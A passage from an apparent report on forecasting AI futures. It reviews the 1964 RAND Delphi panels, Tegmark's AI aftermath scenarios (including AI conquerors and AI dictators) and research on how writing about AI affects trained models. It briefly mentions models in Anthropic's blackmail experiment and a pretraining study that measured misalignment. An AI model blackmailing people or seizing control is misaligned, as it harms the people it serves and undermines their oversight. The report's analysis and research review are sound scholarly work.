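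Gordon and Helmer presented this as a success because the panel had come closer to agreement, but it had also moved further from the truth. The wider range of the third round reached into the 2020s, when AI systems could read such questions in English, diagrams included. The clearer wording may explain the change, so the change doesn't prove that consultation made the experts' forecasts worse, but it does show that a panel can converge on a mistake. The original question was much closer to what someone reading about the robot empire wants to know, and it disappeared because nobody could give it a clear date.

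More lenient grading can make the record look much better. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) writes that many of the predictions came true, including automatic translation. But the panels expected translating machines to be helping worldwide communication by 1984, when computers still translated badly. If a forecaster gets credit whenever an invention eventually appears, only impossible inventions count as failures. Bauman is stricter about population. The panel expected roughly 8 billion people in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

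(She also attributes to one panellist the idea of lifting enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. The panel did consider controlling gravity, but Gordon and Helmer thought of the troops themselves.)

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, Richard Albright assessed the forecasts in 2002 with a panel of experts, who judged fewer than half to be good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communications did best, at about 80%.

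Past errors don't provide a simple correction for later forecasts. The 1964 panel expected clever machines decades too early, while the 2022 forecasters expected a mathematical gold medal too late. Adding thirty years to every prediction because of the first error would have made the second one worse.

Gordon and Helmer found a useful pattern in the disagreement. If a panel's median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, that range would be roughly 1988 to 2024. If the same pattern held for longer periods, a panel that in 2000 expected robots to join a network in 2235 would have had a middle range of about 2157 to 2392. A range that wide is a reason to read a date as exact as 2235 as a detail in a story. However, this calculation stretches the rule well beyond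 the half-century it came from, and a range of opinions doesn't measure error.

Gordon and Helmer no longer claimed a consensus for 2100 and offered only a picture of what thoughtful people found conceivable. The year-3000 study came with a similar disclaimer, which was much better justified because its target date was 900 years later.

### Covering the possibilities

If nobody can say which scenario will come true, a writer can try to cover them all. The physicist Max Tegmark tries to do this in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve "AI aftermath scenarios". This report uses his names for the scenarios and groups them by who ends up in control.

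| Who is in control | Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|
| AI governs or manages people | Benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper |
| AI replaces people | Conquerors, descendants |
| People and machines share the world | Libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia |
| People keep control of a superintelligence or limit its role | Enslaved god, gatekeeper |
| Superintelligence never arrives | 1984, reversion, self-destruction |

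In the "protector god" scenario, an AI looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. In "gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only to prevent anyone from building another. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans AI research, and in "reversion", people return to a simpler, Amish-style life.

Several earlier stories fit these categories neatly. Moravec's mind children are descendants, Sable is a conqueror, and the artificial life forms that secretly encourage religion in "The Great Divides" behave like a protector god. Gordon's robots are harder to place, since in their prime they are somewhere between benevolent dictators and zookeepers. The cyborgs who come after them neither confine a superintelligence nor go back to a simple life.

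The list has this difficulty because it describes conditions instead of histories. Gordon's world passes through several of these conditions, so a reader has to choose a date before classifying it. The same difference separated Kahn's scenarios, which described paths, from those of Wilson and Wack, which described end states. Conditions are easier to compare, but they don't show whether a benevolent dictator is likely to become a conqueror later.

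A list made by thinking of interesting cases may also have gaps. Starting with yes-or-no questions could reduce this risk, such as whether superintelligence exists, whether people survive and whether people make the important decisions. Every possible future fits some combination of answers, so none is left out, although the combinations are less vivid than a scenario like the protector god. Neither method produces probabilities. Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios have AI in charge, but that doesn't make the chance of machine rule five in twelve, because he could have split "conquerors" into ten scenarios without making conquest more likely.

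*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and two colleagues, covers the same thousand-year span as the Millennium Project's study, but it uses Earth's possible futures as examples of what astronomers could look for when searching for civilisations on other planets. The technosphere is everything that technology has added to a planet, including its effects on the air. The researchers built ten scenarios, checked that each was internally consistent, and worked out what a distant telescope might detect.

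Of the ten scenarios, three have stopped growing and remain stable, two have collapsed and then settled down, one swings between growth and collapse, and four are still growing. Moravec and Gordon both send their machines to the stars as though this were the natural next step, but only one scenario in this deliberately varied set grows fast enough that it might spread to other stars.

These categories can't settle whether people or machines are in charge, since a robot empire or a democracy could be stable, growing or collapsing. The researchers also work out each technosphere from the human needs it has to meet, which is sensible for a world with people in it but a poor guide to one run by machines for their own purposes. An astronomer would also have trouble telling a world run by people from one run by machines. Three of the ten future Earths have extensive technology, but their atmospheric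 spectra would look just like that of Earth before farming.

### Stories that change the odds

A published forecast can affect the thing it describes. One of the 1964 panellists raised this as an objection, and Gordon and Helmer answered it with a little mathematics. Suppose that announcing a probability *x* for some event changes its real probability to *f*(*x*). The forecast is consistent if the forecaster can find a value that remains correct after the announcement:

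*f*(*x*) = *x*

Suppose an AI catastrophe would have a 20% chance if nobody warned of it, but warnings make governments more careful, so that each ten points of announced risk removes six points of real risk. If a forecaster announces a risk of *x*, the real risk becomes *f*(*x*) = 0.20 − 0.6*x*. A forecaster who announces 20% brings the real risk down to 8% and looks like an alarmist. The consistent forecast, which matches the real risk after it is announced, is 12.5%. If each ten points of announced risk instead added five points of real risk, the consistent forecast would be 40%. Gordon and Helmer firmly denied that publishing their own results could change history, but the same reasoning applies to scenarios that many people read.

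A warning can help prevent what it predicts only if it makes people more concerned. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern.

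This is good evidence against the complaint that stories about machine takeover distract the public from everyday problems, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about long scenarios, because a headline takes seconds to read and has no plot, and the researchers measured opinions soon afterwards, not what people did or believed a year later. People can also become more worried without becoming better informed, and a vivid but badly reasoned story might frighten them as much as a careful one.

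Stories can also reach language models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that include a great deal of writing about AI. Sceptics suggested that the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment might have been continuing a familiar plot. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI has any effect on the models trained on it. They varied the amount of text about AI systems behaving badly or well that they used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

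Models pretrained with more artificial documents about misaligned AI behaved noticeably worse. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. *Post-training*, which developers normally do after pretraining to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

The researchers trained the models themselves and deliberately changed the text, so they could show that the text caused the difference, which studying finished commercial models could not have shown. But their models were small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones might respond differently. A score on a set of test questions also doesn't show whether a model would try to take power. And the drop from 45% to 9% came from a large number of specially written documents, so it doesn't measure the influence of the novels and warnings already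 on the internet.

Discouraging stories about dangerous machines would do more harm than good, because governments can't prepare for a danger that nobody is willing to describe. Changing the pretraining data seems easier. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment when they choose this data, and in their experiment adding good examples of AI behavior helped a great deal. Developers can add such examples without removing anyone's warning. A single story such as Gordon's, among billions of pages, would probably make no measurable difference either way.
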